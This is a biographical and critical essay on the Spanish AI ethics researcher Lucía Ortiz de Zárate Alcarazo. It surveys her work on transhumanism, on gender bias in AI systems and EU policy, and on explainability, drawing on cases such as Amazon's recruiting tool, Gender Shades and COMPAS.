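# Lucía Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo: her career and her work on the ethics and governance of AI

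## From physics and philosophy to AI ethics: training, posts and projects

Lucía Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo is a Spanish researcher who works on the ethics and governance of artificial intelligence (AI). She took degrees in physics and philosophy, then turned to political science for her doctoral research at the Universidad Autónoma de Madrid (UAM). She publishes mostly in Spanish, in philosophy, law and political science journals and in general-interest magazines. She has written about gender bias in AI, the explanations people need when an algorithm helps decide their case, and how AI may limit freedom and consume natural resources.

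Her first article on AI policy came out in 2021, while European institutions were still working out their own policy. The European Commission had begun drafting a common ethical and legal framework for AI in 2018. She mostly discusses systems from that period: facial recognition, software that ranks job applicants, voice assistants and the simple chatbots on public websites.

### Degrees and a catalogue of stars

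Both of her bachelor's degrees are from the Universidad Complutense de Madrid. In the biographical note to her 2023 article on behavioural policy, *Políticas conductuales inteligentes*, she lists two prizes from those years, an extraordinary end-of-degree award and an alumni prize for 2018/2019. In the note to an undated congress paper with the same title, which cites work up to 2021, she specifies that the first prize was for philosophy and the second for the best degree record.

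The same note lists two master's degrees, one in astrophysics and one in democracy and government. It also mentions a JAE-Intro grant, which introduces students to research, at the Institute of Philosophy of the CSIC, Spain's national research council. She gives no dates for these, so the order of the degrees is unknown, though astrophysics first would fit the rest of her path.

Her earliest listed publication is a 2016 astronomy conference paper on the Galactic O-Star Catalog and its accompanying spectroscopic survey. The catalogue covers the Milky Way's O-type stars, the hottest and most massive ordinary stars. The paper is listed in *Ortiz De Zarate Alcarazo, Lucia*, her profile on the research portal of Consorcio Madroño, a Madrid university library consortium. She is the third of at least thirteen authors and, judging by the date of her prizes, was probably still an undergraduate at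 the time.

### Transhumanism and the authority of science

The oldest philosophical article on the portal is Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo's *El transhumanismo o el fin de las esencias* (2020), or "Transhumanism or the end of essences", which lists her affiliation as the Complutense. Transhumanism is the movement for improving human beings through technology, and AI is one of the two routes the article describes. Some transhumanists hope to copy brains into machines, while others look to drugs and genetic engineering. She examines the dispute between transhumanists and their conservative critics, particularly whether the critics are justified in relying on the philosophy they use.

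In her account, transhumanists hold that human beings have no essence worth protecting, so people may reshape themselves as they please, provided they consent. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher and one of the movement's founders, traces the idea to Giovanni Pico della Mirandola's oration of 1486, which describes man as free to shape his own being.

The opponents, whom she calls (bio)conservatives, draw on the political theorist Francis Fukuyama. He defines human nature as the behaviour and characteristics typical of the species that come from genes more than from environment. He uses "typical" in a statistical sense. Better diets raised the average height of the Japanese after the Second World War, for example, but genes limit how far diet can change height. A person who eats too little eventually dies instead of shrinking, and one who eats too much gains fat instead of height. Bioconservatives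 set their moral limit at this genetic range, so a doctor may restore a blind person's sight but should not give anyone the eyesight of a falcon. Fukuyama bases equal human dignity on a "Factor X" beneath these traits, which is whatever remains of a person after one takes away everything accidental.

Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo objects that this is not an essence in Aristotle's sense, although several bioconservatives appeal to Aristotle, openly or otherwise. For Aristotle, a living thing is a compound of matter and form. In a human being the form is the rational soul, which organises the body and gives the whole its purpose. The bioconservatives replace the soul with a collection of traits that are often genetic and always at least partly material. She then argues that genes cannot be the essence. A corpse keeps its genetic material after losing the principle that made it a living human being.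 Genes also differ from person to person, whereas an essence must be common to all. Finally, the organism uses its genes as material and does not get its purpose from them.

Bioconservatives must then explain why, if a human being is a set of traits in a certain proportion, that proportion should not be changed. A strict Aristotelian can answer that the soul is one thing and not a set, but the bioconservative, she argues, has no answer. The transhumanist also sees a person as a bundle of traits, but accepts that their proportion may be changed, and so has the stronger position.

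Fukuyama could reply with a point that she reports earlier in the article but does not return to. In his account, human traits depend on one another, because emotion runs through reason and helps it work, and moral choice needs both. If he is right, changing the proportion of these traits could damage the whole even without a soul to hold it together. This is a partial answer, since it would support caution more than a fixed limit.

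She also criticizes the transhumanists. She argues that Bostrom contradicts himself by denying that there is a human nature and then defending its manipulation. She finds it odd that a movement that stresses the influence of culture writes so much about genetic modification. She also accepts that people can oppose enhancement on other grounds, such as the inequality it might produce. Still, she ends by predicting that the bioconservatives are probably fighting something inevitable, since no parent will deny a child the intelligence that enhanced classmates have. This is a claim about what people will want, and nothing in the analysis of Aristotle supports it. It is also hard to reconcile with her later essays, which treat AI as a project that a society may question.

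Two other pieces are about science. In 2020 she wrote in the newspaper El País about why people trust science, and in 2022 she contributed a chapter on Thomas Kuhn to the collection *El desmontaje de la filosofía*. Kuhn, an American historian of science, argued that sciences advance through long periods of work within one framework, interrupted by revolutions, and that there is no neutral measure for comparing rival frameworks. Her subtitle lists discontinuity, irrationality and incommensurability, the implications of his view that philosophers have disputed ever since. She had already used the last term in the transhumanism article, where she suggests that the clash between Aristotle and the bioconservatives may come from the incommensurability of two systems.

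### The move to political science

Her biographical notes do not give her reasons for moving from physics to philosophy and then to government. Transhumanism may have made AI a philosophical subject for her, and the master's degree in democracy and government may have turned her towards what states do with it, but she has not said so herself. The journal Logos accepted the transhumanism article, which listed her affiliation as Complutense, in March 2020. By December 2021 she was submitting work from UAM, where she joined the Department of Political Science and International Relations as a predoctoral researcher.

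Her two main co-authors are J. Ignacio Criado, a political scientist at UAM who studies digital government and the use of AI in public administration, and Ariana Guevara-Gómez, a researcher at the same university who works on gender and technology policy. The three compared EU and Spanish AI policy in a 2021 article. Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo and Guevara-Gómez also wrote a report that year for Fundación Alternativas, a Spanish think tank. The report is listed in the bibliography of Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo's *Sesgos de género en la inteligencia artificial* (2023).

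From this period on, much of her work is about algorithmic governance. In the congress paper she uses the term for the transformation of the public sector by AI and other technologies that rely on "intelligent" algorithms, meaning ones that learn from data. Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo's *Explicabilidad (de la inteligencia artificial)* (2022), an article on explaining AI decisions, gives a fuller account, in which algorithms come between citizens and the administration. They handle paperwork and process claims, help to deliver services in health, justice and employment, and produce recommendations for officials on both the government's own decisions and decisions about individuals. The term covers both an algorithm that only sorts incoming forms and one that recommends who gets a benefit, although the second has far more serious consequences.

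She takes the expression from earlier scholars, among them Natascha Just and Michael Latzer, whose 2017 article is about how algorithms select what people see on the internet. She narrows it by applying it to the state. Others use it more loosely, to cover the regulation of AI as well as its use in governing. She uses a separate phrase for regulation, "the governance of algorithms", and calls for new models of it in her 2023 essay on gender bias.

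In her 2022 article, she also describes how governments hope to use AI to detect problems earlier and to provide faster, more efficient services that are always available and fit the individual. She accepts that these benefits are likely, but worries about what happens to people's rights when an AI system is wrong and who is then responsible for the error.

### Projects and funding

The largest project linked to her work is On Trust-CM, an inter-university programme on the "culture of legality", which covers good government, the fight against corruption and why people lose confidence in institutions. Her 2022 article acknowledges support from the programme and the European Social Fund. The programme ran from January 1, 2020 to April 30, 2023, according to the Universidad Carlos III de Madrid's project record, *ON TRUST/CM. Programa interuniversitario en cultura de la legalidad*.

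Comunidad de Madrid's *Programas de I+D en CCSS y Humanidades 2019* (2024), a presentation of the programme's results, puts the grant at €215,050, for seven research groups at six Madrid institutions, with 64 researchers with doctorates and 20 doctoral students. The programme added AI and algorithms in public administration, among other aims, to its older work on corruption, which helps explain why a programme about legality supported an article on explaining AI. Its results include seven issues of the law journal Eunomía and fifty new entries for a lexicon of the culture of legality. Her article appeared in Eunomía's section for such entries, so it is probably one of the fifty.

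A second, much smaller project ran from January 1 to November 2, 2022. Alfonso Iglesias Velasco, a specialist in international law at UAM, led this study of security and defence in the era of algorithmic governance. Consorcio Madroño's portal lists three researchers, Iglesias Velasco, Raquel Jorge Ricart and Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo, and a budget of €3,000.80. It lists no publication on defence by Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo from the project.

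She also joined a UAM team that studied the ethics and philosophy of neurotechnologies, devices that read or alter brain activity. The work came under the Digital Rights Charter, a Spanish government statement of how people's rights apply in digital life. This account comes from *Lucía Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo*, a profile by Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society that gives no dates or results for the team. The topic is close to that of her transhumanism article, since a device that can repair a brain might also enhance one.

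### Fellowships and recognition

In November 2021 she joined the "35 under 35" list of the think tank CIDOB (2021), the Barcelona Centre for International Affairs, which runs the scheme with support from Banco Santander. The list recognises people aged 35 or younger with the potential to lead in their fields, including officials, business people, journalists, activists and academics. The theme of that second edition was algorithmic governance and AI, and the centre presented the members at an online forum on November 11. The forum's programme does not name them, so the sources for her place on the list are her own biographical note and her Harvard profile.

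By July 2023 she was also an associate researcher at the Círculo de Bellas Artes, a cultural centre in Madrid, and had a visiting fellowship for 2023/2024 in the Program on Science, Technology and Society at Harvard Kennedy School. Her Harvard profile lists interests well beyond public administration: ecofeminism, technological colonialism, technology's relationship with nature, and "sociotechnical imaginaries". Sheila Jasanoff, who founded the Harvard program, developed that last idea with Sang-Hyun Kim. It refers to a society's shared picture of the desirable future it expects science and technology to bring about.

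Ortiz de Zárate has also taken a more public role, commenting on AI for Science Media Centre España, an office that collects expert comment for journalists. Its page *Lucía Ortiz de Zárate* includes her reactions to the provisional agreement on the EU's AI Act in December 2023 and to a study that used the language model GPT-3 to look for early signs of Alzheimer's disease in speech.

Two further details have much weaker support. The Org's *Lucía Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo*, an undated entry on a website of company organisation charts, places her on Eunomía's editorial team and mentions research experience at the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile. The editorial role is easy to believe because she has published an article in Eunomía. The entry does not say when or why she was in Chile.

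### The doctorate and her present post

The entry on The Org also contradicts itself about her doctorate. It lists her both as a predoctoral researcher at UAM and as the holder of a UAM doctorate in law, government and public policy. Most likely, someone entered a doctorate still in progress as a finished degree, but she may have completed it and had only part of the entry updated.

Better sources suggest that her thesis remained unfinished until at least the end of 2023. Her note of July 2023 lists her as a predoctoral researcher, as does the Science Media Centre España page with her comment on the AI Act. Harvard's profile lists her as a Ph.D. candidate, but carries a warning that it concerns a past fellow and may be out of date. The congress paper gives the thesis's subject as the ethics and governance of AI. None of these sources gives its title, supervisor or defence date. Criado's work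 with her does not show that he supervised it.

Consorcio Madroño last updated her page on September 24, 2025. The page still listed a UAM email address, but it gave no post and no publication later than 2023. Its statement that she has no supervised theses refers to other people's theses, not her own. None of the profiles mentions teaching, and no dated source shows where she worked in 2025 or 2026.

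## Gender in AI systems and in AI policy

Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo's first work on AI policy was about gender. In *Feminist perspectives to artificial intelligence*, Guevara-Gómez, Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo and Criado (2021) examined what EU institutions and the Spanish government assumed, expected and knew about gender when they planned for AI. They chose the EU because it sets rules for its member states, and Spain because it ranked eighth in the European Gender Equality Index and may influence how Latin America adopts AI.

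### Technological frames and two meanings of gender

The article starts from the idea that people and organisations act on a simplified picture of the world. A technological frame is the part of that picture that concerns technology. It consists of the assumptions, expectations and knowledge through which an organisation understands technology. The concept, from a 1994 article by Wanda Orlikowski and Debra Gash, has three dimensions: the nature of a technology (what it is), the strategy behind it (why the organisation adopts it) and its use (how the organisation puts it into practice). For example, a government describes the nature of AI when it defines AI as software designed by humans, states a strategy when it says that AI should help to close the gender gap, and plans a use when it pays for digital training for women.

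The paper combines this with a distinction from Wendy Faulkner, a scholar of gender and engineering. "Gender in technology" means that the design of a technology reflects and reinforces gender roles. "Gender of technology" is the masculine or feminine character given to a device. A chatbot that understands men's questions better than women's is an example of the first. A chatbot that understands everyone equally well can still have the second problem if it has a woman's name and an eager manner, because it repeats the idea that assistants are women, and more accurate software would not change that.

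Both terms are based on the view that gender and technology shape each other, which the sociologist Judy Wajcman did much to develop. The 2021 article cites Wajcman's work, and Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo later interviewed her for Revista de Occidente, a Spanish cultural magazine.

### What the 23 documents contain

The authors analysed 23 official documents from 2018 to 2020. Of the 19 from the EU, six came from the European Commission, five from its High-Level Expert Group on AI and eight from AI Watch, its monitoring service. The four from Spain were three government strategies and the record of a parliamentary appearance by Carme Artigas, the secretary of state for digitalisation and AI. Each author coded all the documents independently, and the three then checked the coding together. They looked for explicit references to gender, such as "women" or "feminist", and implicit ones, such as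 "justice" or "diversity". The explicit references were these:

| Dimension | EU | Spain |
|---|---|---|
| What AI is | None | None |
| Why adopt it | To support UN development goals such as gender balance | To reduce gender gaps and discrimination |
| How to use it | Data that represent gender; gender-sensitivity training for science and technology teachers | Algorithms without gender bias; digital training for women; gender equality in AI teams; start-ups led by women |

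No definition of AI mentions gender, but in 2019 the expert group changed the EU's definition to say that humans design AI systems. Guevara-Gómez and colleagues see this as an opportunity because, in their view, a government that accepts that people shape technology is more likely to prioritise human rights, including gender equality.

The word "feminism" does not appear in any of the documents. The authors suggest that the institutions wanted to avoid politicising AI, which is plausible, but the documents alone cannot establish a motive. They also found that the texts use "gender" and never "sex", although the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination on grounds of sex. They ask the EU to clarify whether its equality measures concern sex or gender.

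The planned measures all concern gender in technology, but none addresses stereotypes in chatbots or voice assistants. During the lockdown of 2020, many Spanish public bodies introduced chatbots to answer medical questions, and the authors write that most of these had a woman's name, voice or manner of speaking. They therefore doubt the government's commitment. They do not say how many chatbots they looked at. In her 2023 essay on gender bias, Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo names six, including ISSA at the Social Security office, Rosi at Murcia city council and Ada at her own university. Ada is named after the mathematician Ada Lovelace, and Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo remarks that Lovelace's achievements have earned her a job as an assistant instead of a street or library in her name. These six chosen examples illustrate the problem but do not show how common it is.

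The authors call for an openly feminist AI policy. They want more explicit references to gender, attention to the gender of technology as well as gender in technology, and new regulation. They also suggest that EU funding prioritize projects that address gender in design.

They admit that their analysis is exploratory, uses little empirical data besides documents, covers only two cases and treats gender as binary. Guevara-Gómez later covered a wider range of countries in *Estrategias nacionales de inteligencia artificial* (2023), an article on gender in national AI strategies.

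### Do words like "fairness" refer to gender?

A more serious weakness is the rule for implicit references. The authors consider a text gender-sensitive if it mentions gender explicitly or says that AI should promote values such as equity, fairness, diversity or shared benefits. They defend each of eleven such terms. Inclusion counts, for example, because societies have historically excluded women from public life. This shows that the word can cover women, but not that the officials who used it were thinking of them. A plan for the fair treatment of poor regions could also count as gender-sensitive under this rule.

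The rule is even looser for definitions of AI, where the phrase "human-centric AI" counts. The rule can therefore make a document look more gender-sensitive than it is, particularly where explicit references are missing. A stricter rule would count "fairness" only when the same passage mentions women, sex or gender. The authors recognise part of the problem, since they point out that the documents never define "justice" or "equality", and they expect explicit references to achieve more. Their main negative findings do not depend on the rule: definitions of AI leave out gender, no document uses the word "feminism", and no measure deals with feminised assistants.

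The choice of documents may have the opposite effect, because it leaves out the EU's separate policy on gender equality. A 2021 document from the Council of the EU quotes a direct warning that AI could worsen gender inequality, partly through biases that programmers do not notice.

### The comparison with Sweden

Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo and Guevara-Gómez added Sweden to the comparison in their 2021 report for Fundación Alternativas. *Galatea o el problema de género en la inteligencia artificial*, an article in Fundación Telefónica's magazine *Telos*, summarises part of the report. The report distinguishes bias in the data from bias introduced by designers, for instance when they give a customer-service chatbot a female voice. It links the second kind to the shortage of women in the field. Women made up 12% of authors at the main machine learning conferences and about 14% of AI paper authors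 overall. Hiring more women may not be enough, however. The *Information Polity* article notes that researchers disagree about this remedy, and argues that designers' ideas about gender matter whatever their own sex.

Telos describes Sweden as the European country that has done most to use AI against gender discrimination. Ceretai, a project of the Swedish innovation agency, develops tools to detect stereotypes in popular culture. Another project looks for language that excludes women in business, and a third, Rikare II, uses an algorithm to reduce bias in funding for entrepreneurs. Other plans would use AI to mark exams, find pay gaps in company databases, and detect violence against women in emergency calls, video and social media posts.

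These are aims, and Telos reports no results for any of them. Some also carry risks. The AI Act, for example, later classed exam scoring as a high-risk use.

Telos also states that EU strategies do not refer directly to equality between men and women, but only support UN goals that include it. The Information Polity article counts this same link to the UN goals as an explicit reference, which makes the EU's record look better.

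### Amazon's recruiting tool

In her 2023 essay in *Revista de Occidente*, Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo divides AI into data, algorithms and hardware, and argues that gender bias can enter through each. She counts a system's voice and name as hardware, along with its physical form. Estrada Tanck (2026) uses the same three categories in *Inteligencia artificial y derechos humanos de las mujeres y las niñas* to discuss women's rights in international law.

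Her main example of bias from false patterns is software that Amazon developed from 2014 to score job applicants. The company trained it on CVs from earlier recruitment, which covered ten years according to Telos. Most successful applicants for technical jobs had been men, so the software learned to associate being male with being suitable. In her account, it treated sex as one more variable, like a master's degree or five years' experience.

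Jeffrey Dastin's 2018 Reuters report, which made the case public, describes the mechanism more precisely. The software marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Amazon corrected for such terms but could not be sure that the software would not discriminate in other ways, and eventually abandoned the project. Dastin also reported that recruiters looked at the recommendations but never relied on them alone. None of these accounts gives the size of the bias or the number of women it affected.

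As a remedy, Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo proposes that developers first make the training data representative. They should then instruct the algorithm to cancel the variable "man", or any characteristic that identifies someone as male, if it finds a link between that variable and getting the job.

The second step is difficult because hobbies, career breaks and choice of degree all give some indication of a person's sex, and some of them may also be relevant to the job. If developers remove only the obvious indicators, the bias can return through the rest, but removing all of them leaves little of the CV. The first step is also limited, because if managers used to prefer men to equally good women, the software would still learn that preference from a data set with equal numbers of each.

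She limits the proposal to transparent algorithms, whose steps engineers can trace, and excludes opaque "black box" systems because she believes the EU prohibits them. The EU has no such general ban, so her proposal leaves out many of the systems now in use.

### Gender Shades

Her standard example of unrepresentative data is facial recognition. She writes that systems recognised almost 100% of white men but only 35% of women of colour, and refers to studies from as late as 2018 without naming them. The figures very probably come from *Gender Shades* (2018) by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, which the Information Polity article cites. Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs that label a photographed face as male or female. They misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

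She appears to have mistaken the error rate, 35%, for the success rate. The worst program was right about 65% of the time. A success rate of 35% would be lower than the 50% expected from guessing between two labels.

The task also differs from the one she describes. *Gender Shades* tested gender classification, whereas she writes about airports and border controls, where a system identifies a traveller by matching a face to a particular person. A program can mislabel a woman as a man and still match her correctly to her passport photograph, so the paper's error rates are not evidence about border control. Ortiz de Zárate's explanation, that a program trained mostly on white men learns their features best, could still apply to both tasks.

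She mentions two further cases without giving references. In one, an object-recognition system correctly labelled a hammer when a man held it, but labelled it a broom when a woman held it in an otherwise identical picture. In the other, some speech-recognition systems failed to recognise phrases such as "my husband is hitting me".

### Structural bias and technical correction

Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo argues that these failures start in society. Women generate less data partly because they have less leisure and spend less time online. She draws on the philosopher Sandra Harding's point that the usual division of time into work and leisure leaves out housework and care. Stereotypes are also so widespread that an algorithm may find them even in data auditors have approved. She writes that technology, unless viewed critically, is just an expensive way to reproduce old practices.

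Others put more trust in technical fixes. Galdon-Clavell and Pirela-Ríos argue that AI is not neutral but can be fair, according to Ekos' *PNUD advierte que la IA con sesgos reales es uno de los nuevos retos para la igualdad de género*, an article based on a 2025 UN Development Programme report. They call for representative and documented data, fairness metrics, independent audits and ways to compensate people for harm, and consider these standards already achievable.

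The history of *Gender Shades* supports them. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini tested newer versions of the same three products and found that errors had fallen most for darker-skinned women. Publicity and better engineering had reduced a large gap without society changing first.

Amazon's software is better evidence for her side, because it had accurately learned the company's past decisions, and the problem lay in those decisions. An audit could detect this, but someone would still have to decide what makes a good applicant. Feminised assistants are also hard to call a technical error, since a company can deliberately choose a female voice and the product will work as intended.

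The two positions are closer than they seem, because most of the remedies in her essay are corrective: audited data, transparent algorithms and instructions to ignore sex. Testing can also cover more than accuracy. Spain's Instituto de las Mujeres, a government equality body, has published Carrillo Murcia and Vicente Ripoll's *Desarrollo de métodos de evaluación del sesgo de género en los chatbots*, on how to evaluate AI chatbots for gender bias. She adds the demand that designers and governments treat equality as a goal from the start. Macho Stadler (2025) still linked her to that demand in *Propuestas para una inteligencia artificial feminista*, which featured her in connection with a conference on gender and science communication that a unit of the University of the Basque Country held on May 15.

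### How far the AI Act took up gender

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, after the last of the 23 documents had appeared. While the Act was still under negotiation, Senent Vidal and Ventura Franch argued in *Inteligencia artificial e igualdad de mujeres y hombres* (2024) that AI law should explicitly prevent discrimination against women and also promote equality. The final text does more to prevent such discrimination than to promote equality.

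Baroni and Padovani (2025), in *AI, democracy and gender equality*, found the term "gender equality" in three places in the AI Act. Two are recitals, introductory paragraphs that explain a law but do not create duties. The third is Article 95, on voluntary codes of conduct. They still conclude that the Act uses gender equality as a foundational principle, which seems overstated because the term appears in none of its binding duties.

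Karagianni (2025), in *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act through a Gender Lens*, lists the same three places and finds the word "women" in two more recitals. References to discrimination are much more frequent, and some are in binding articles, including the one on data quality. These resemble the implicit references described in the Information Polity article, but "discrimination" has a legal meaning, which gives it a force that "fairness" in a strategy paper lacks. EU law already prohibits sex discrimination, so a duty to check data for discriminatory bias protects women without naming them.

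Karagianni attributes the absence of gender equality from earlier drafts of the Act largely to Polish opposition, but that dispute was over a different text. Baroni and Padovani explain that one member state objected to the term in October 2020, during negotiations on Council conclusions about AI and fundamental rights. The Commission did not propose the Act until six months later. The episode still shows that the term was politically sensitive, which gives some support to the 2021 suggestion that institutions were avoiding "feminism" for similar reasons.

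The Act restricts systems that use people's bodies or faces to sort them by sensitive characteristics such as race or sexual orientation. Karagianni notes that gender is not on the list, although European data protection authorities had recommended including it. Software of the kind that *Gender Shades* tested therefore falls outside that prohibition.

Baroni and Padovani worry about recruitment. The Act normally treats hiring software as high-risk, but its exemptions might let some products avoid the safeguards. The danger is probably smaller for a tool like Amazon's, because the exemptions do not apply to listed systems that profile individuals, and scoring applicants would usually count as profiling.

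Karagianni recommends adding a gender impact assessment to the Act's existing fundamental rights checks. Assessors would ask how a system affects people of different genders, whether it widens or narrows inequalities, and how gender combines with race, class or disability. Karagianni also warns that combining several kinds of assessment could produce duplicate paperwork but little protection.

Compensation is another weak point. In February 2025 the Commission abandoned a proposed directive on liability for harm involving AI, so, as Baroni and Padovani point out, women who suffer algorithmic discrimination must rely on national law. Still, the EU is no less attentive to gender than most countries. Baroni and Padovani cite a 2024 UNESCO study in which only 18 of 138 countries had frameworks with any significant reference to gender and AI.

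Neither Karagianni nor Baroni and Padovani report any rule in the Act on the gender that companies and public bodies give to their chatbots.

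## Explainability and European regulation

When a bank or public office uses an algorithm to decide someone's case, that person may want to know how the algorithm reached its result. In her 2022 Eunomía article, Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo discusses what counts as an explanation, who needs one and when the law should require it. She starts from the EU's 2019 ethical framework, under which AI should respect human autonomy, prevent harm, be fair and be explainable. She considers explainability probably the least explored of these four principles and notes that the EU had not defined it precisely.

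### Explainability and related terms

Some researchers use "explainability" and "interpretability" as synonyms for the ability to present an AI system in terms that people understand. For others, explainability also requires the explanation to match what the system really does. For example, if a bank tells an applicant that income decided the case, when the software relied mostly on the applicant's postcode, the explanation is easy to understand but false.

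By transparency, she means that a system's data, algorithms and steps are visible, and by traceability, that people can follow the whole process from the data to the result. She treats both as requirements for explainability, but someone must still translate the computer's language into a human one. For example, publishing a program's code makes it more transparent, but most people would learn nothing from it.

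Because researchers disagree on how to define explainability, she adopts UNESCO's definition, "making intelligible and providing insight into the outcome of AI systems". It also covers the input, output and behaviour of each component algorithm, and how each contributes to the result. She chose it because 193 states had endorsed it, but she cites the first draft. In that draft, results and the steps leading to them "should be" understandable and traceable, while in the version UNESCO's members adopted in November 2021 they only "should aim to be". Neither version explicitly requires explanations to be accurate, so the definition does not settle the disagreement among researchers.

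### Why people need explanations

Her first reason is technical. Engineers who can trace how a system reached a result can find out whether the data or the algorithm was at fault, and repair it.

The same knowledge helps with accountability. She follows the political scientist Andreas Schedler, for whom accountability includes the citizens' right to information and the duty of those in power to disclose it. Her example is a self-driving car that kills a pedestrian who is crossing legally. The passenger, the engineers, the manufacturer and the government that allowed the car on the road could all be responsible. She argues that no one can be held to account unless an explanation reveals the fault.

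This claim is too strong, at least for compensation. A law can make the manufacturer or an insurer pay for injuries regardless of what went wrong inside the car, and legislators often choose such rules because victims struggle to prove a fault. Explanations matter more for deciding who is to blame and for preventing future accidents.

She also argues that engineers can transfer a system successfully to a new setting only if they understand its behaviour, and that citizens have a right to information. Explanations may also build trust, without which people may reject the technology. But explanations take time and effort, so she does not think every transparent system must be explainable. She suggests that public bodies offer explanations when they first introduce AI, even where the law does not require it, because uncertainty and distrust are greatest then.

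### Explanations for experts and citizens

She distinguishes two audiences for explanations, experts and citizens, although an AI engineer is also a citizen when dealing with the tax office. She thinks the code itself can be the explanation for experts, since they can work with it. Citizens need a rigorous explanation in ordinary language.

Her view of experts applies better to a short program than to a large neural network. Páez (2025), in *Transparencia, explicabilidad y confianza en los sistemas de aprendizaje automático*, distinguishes two kinds of opacity. Legal opacity arises when a company or government keeps a system secret, even if it is simple. Epistemic opacity arises when a system is too complex for anyone, even its designers, to understand. In a deep neural network, data pass through many layers of calculation, and the effect of changing one input depends on the values of all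 the others. An engineer could therefore see every number in the network without knowing why it rejected a particular applicant. Disclosure removes legal opacity, but experts still need help to overcome epistemic opacity.

Explanations for citizens differ in precision (how closely and in how much detail they match the system) and completeness (how much of the system they cover). A public body might describe one representative part precisely, or the whole system more vaguely.

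Explanations can also be descriptive, covering how a system works, or justificatory, covering the criteria or reasons behind a decision. Many researchers expect citizens to prefer the justificatory kind, but Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo thinks it is too early to say. She expects people to want a different kind of explanation from software that helps with a tax return than from software that helps a doctor diagnose them.

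### The refused loan

Her main example of a justificatory explanation is a counterfactual, which describes what would have led to a different result. For example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused a loan because the applicant earns €30,000 a year, and that it would have granted the loan if the applicant earned €45,000 or more. She takes this type of explanation from a 2017 article by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell.

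The general method is to look for the smallest change in a person's data that reverses the decision. If *x* is the applicant's data and *f* is the system, then *f(x)* = refuse. The bank looks for alternative data *x′*, as close as possible to *x*, for which *f(x′)* = grant. Here *x′* differs from *x* only in income, which is €15,000 higher, so the applicant would have to earn 50% more.

In her terms, this is a justificatory explanation for a citizen, precise about one case but far from complete. The applicant learns something useful, but not why the bank requires €45,000, or whether a smaller loan or a guarantor would have been enough. The explanation could also be true and still hide discrimination. If the bank required €45,000 from women but only €35,000 from men, a woman would need a second counterfactual, in which only her sex changed, to discover the difference.

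The example also conflicts with her view that explainability requires transparency. Anyone who can run the system repeatedly with altered data can find a counterfactual without seeing the code or the training data. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell recommend the method partly for this reason, and the title of their paper includes the phrase "without opening the black box". Either a counterfactual is not a full explanation, or explainability does not always require transparency. UNESCO's definition suggests that a counterfactual is not a full explanation, since it requires understanding each component and not just the result.

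### The Loomis case

Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo uses the American case of Eric Loomis as an example of racial bias. In her account, a court convicted him on the basis of estimates by COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes. Years later, she writes, it emerged that race was one of the program's variables. She explains that COMPAS had learned from data in which more black men than white men had convictions and black men had longer sentences.

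The Supreme Court of Wisconsin's opinion in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) does not support this account. Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent, so COMPAS did not convict him. The judge used the COMPAS score at sentencing, as one of several grounds for refusing probation. Loomis received six years in confinement and five under supervision, and the judge later said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS.

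Loomis objected that the program took gender into account, that it judged him by data about groups, and that its secrecy prevented him from checking its accuracy. He did not base his appeal on race, and the court does not name race as an input. It describes scores based largely on criminal history, with limited use of other factors such as drug use and criminal associates. It warns that these factors may correlate with race, which could produce racial bias even if race is not a variable.

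The case is better evidence for her argument about explanations. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, treated its method as a trade secret and did not disclose how it weighed each factor. The court replied that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers about his record and dispute the resulting scores. He could therefore see much of the input and all of the output, but not how COMPAS calculated the scores.

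The Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to keep using COMPAS, but not to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be. It also required reports containing the scores to warn judges that the method was secret, that the scores might be biased against minorities and that no study had validated them in Wisconsin.

### Finding bias without an explanation

She concludes that the other ethical principles depend on explainability, because it is hard to imagine AI that is fair, harmless and respectful of autonomy without it. Yet the strongest evidence of racial bias in COMPAS came from journalists at ProPublica, who had no access to its formula. In 2016 they compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with the defendants' later criminal records. Among those who did not reoffend, the program had rated about 45% of black defendants as higher risk, but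 only about 23% of white defendants. *Gender Shades* also found unequal error rates in commercial products by testing their results.

Northpointe disputed ProPublica's analysis, arguing that the scores were fair because a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for black and white defendants. If two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect program generally cannot meet this standard and also have equal error rates in both groups. Someone still has to choose between the two standards, even if the formula is fully explained.

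Audits of this kind have limits too, since they need data on many people and cannot establish whether a particular defendant's score is wrong. They may also reveal that a system treats groups unequally without identifying what engineers need to repair. Auditors can test fairness between groups without explanations, but a person who wants to contest a decision usually needs one. This supports a weaker version of her claim, that explainability is one of several ways to protect the other principles.

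### Do explanations build trust?

Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo, who had written about trust in science two years earlier, considers it reasonable to expect people to trust AI more when they understand it. She adds that trust also depends on prejudice and on the reputation of the institution using the system. She reports a 2021 study by Upol Ehsan and Mark Riedl in which people most trusted an analytical explanation in mathematical and computational language, even though it should have been the hardest to understand. She suggests that they may have taken it as a sign of competence.

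Ehsan and Riedl consider this a danger and call it an "explainability pitfall". An explanation that impresses people without informing them may lead them to trust a bad system.

In more recent work, Páez describes the belief that transparency promotes trust as more an assumption than a finding, and reports that explanations do not always increase trust and sometimes reduce it. He also cites research in which people rarely go against an algorithm's recommendation. If so, a judge or official who trusts the software more could be less likely to correct its mistakes.

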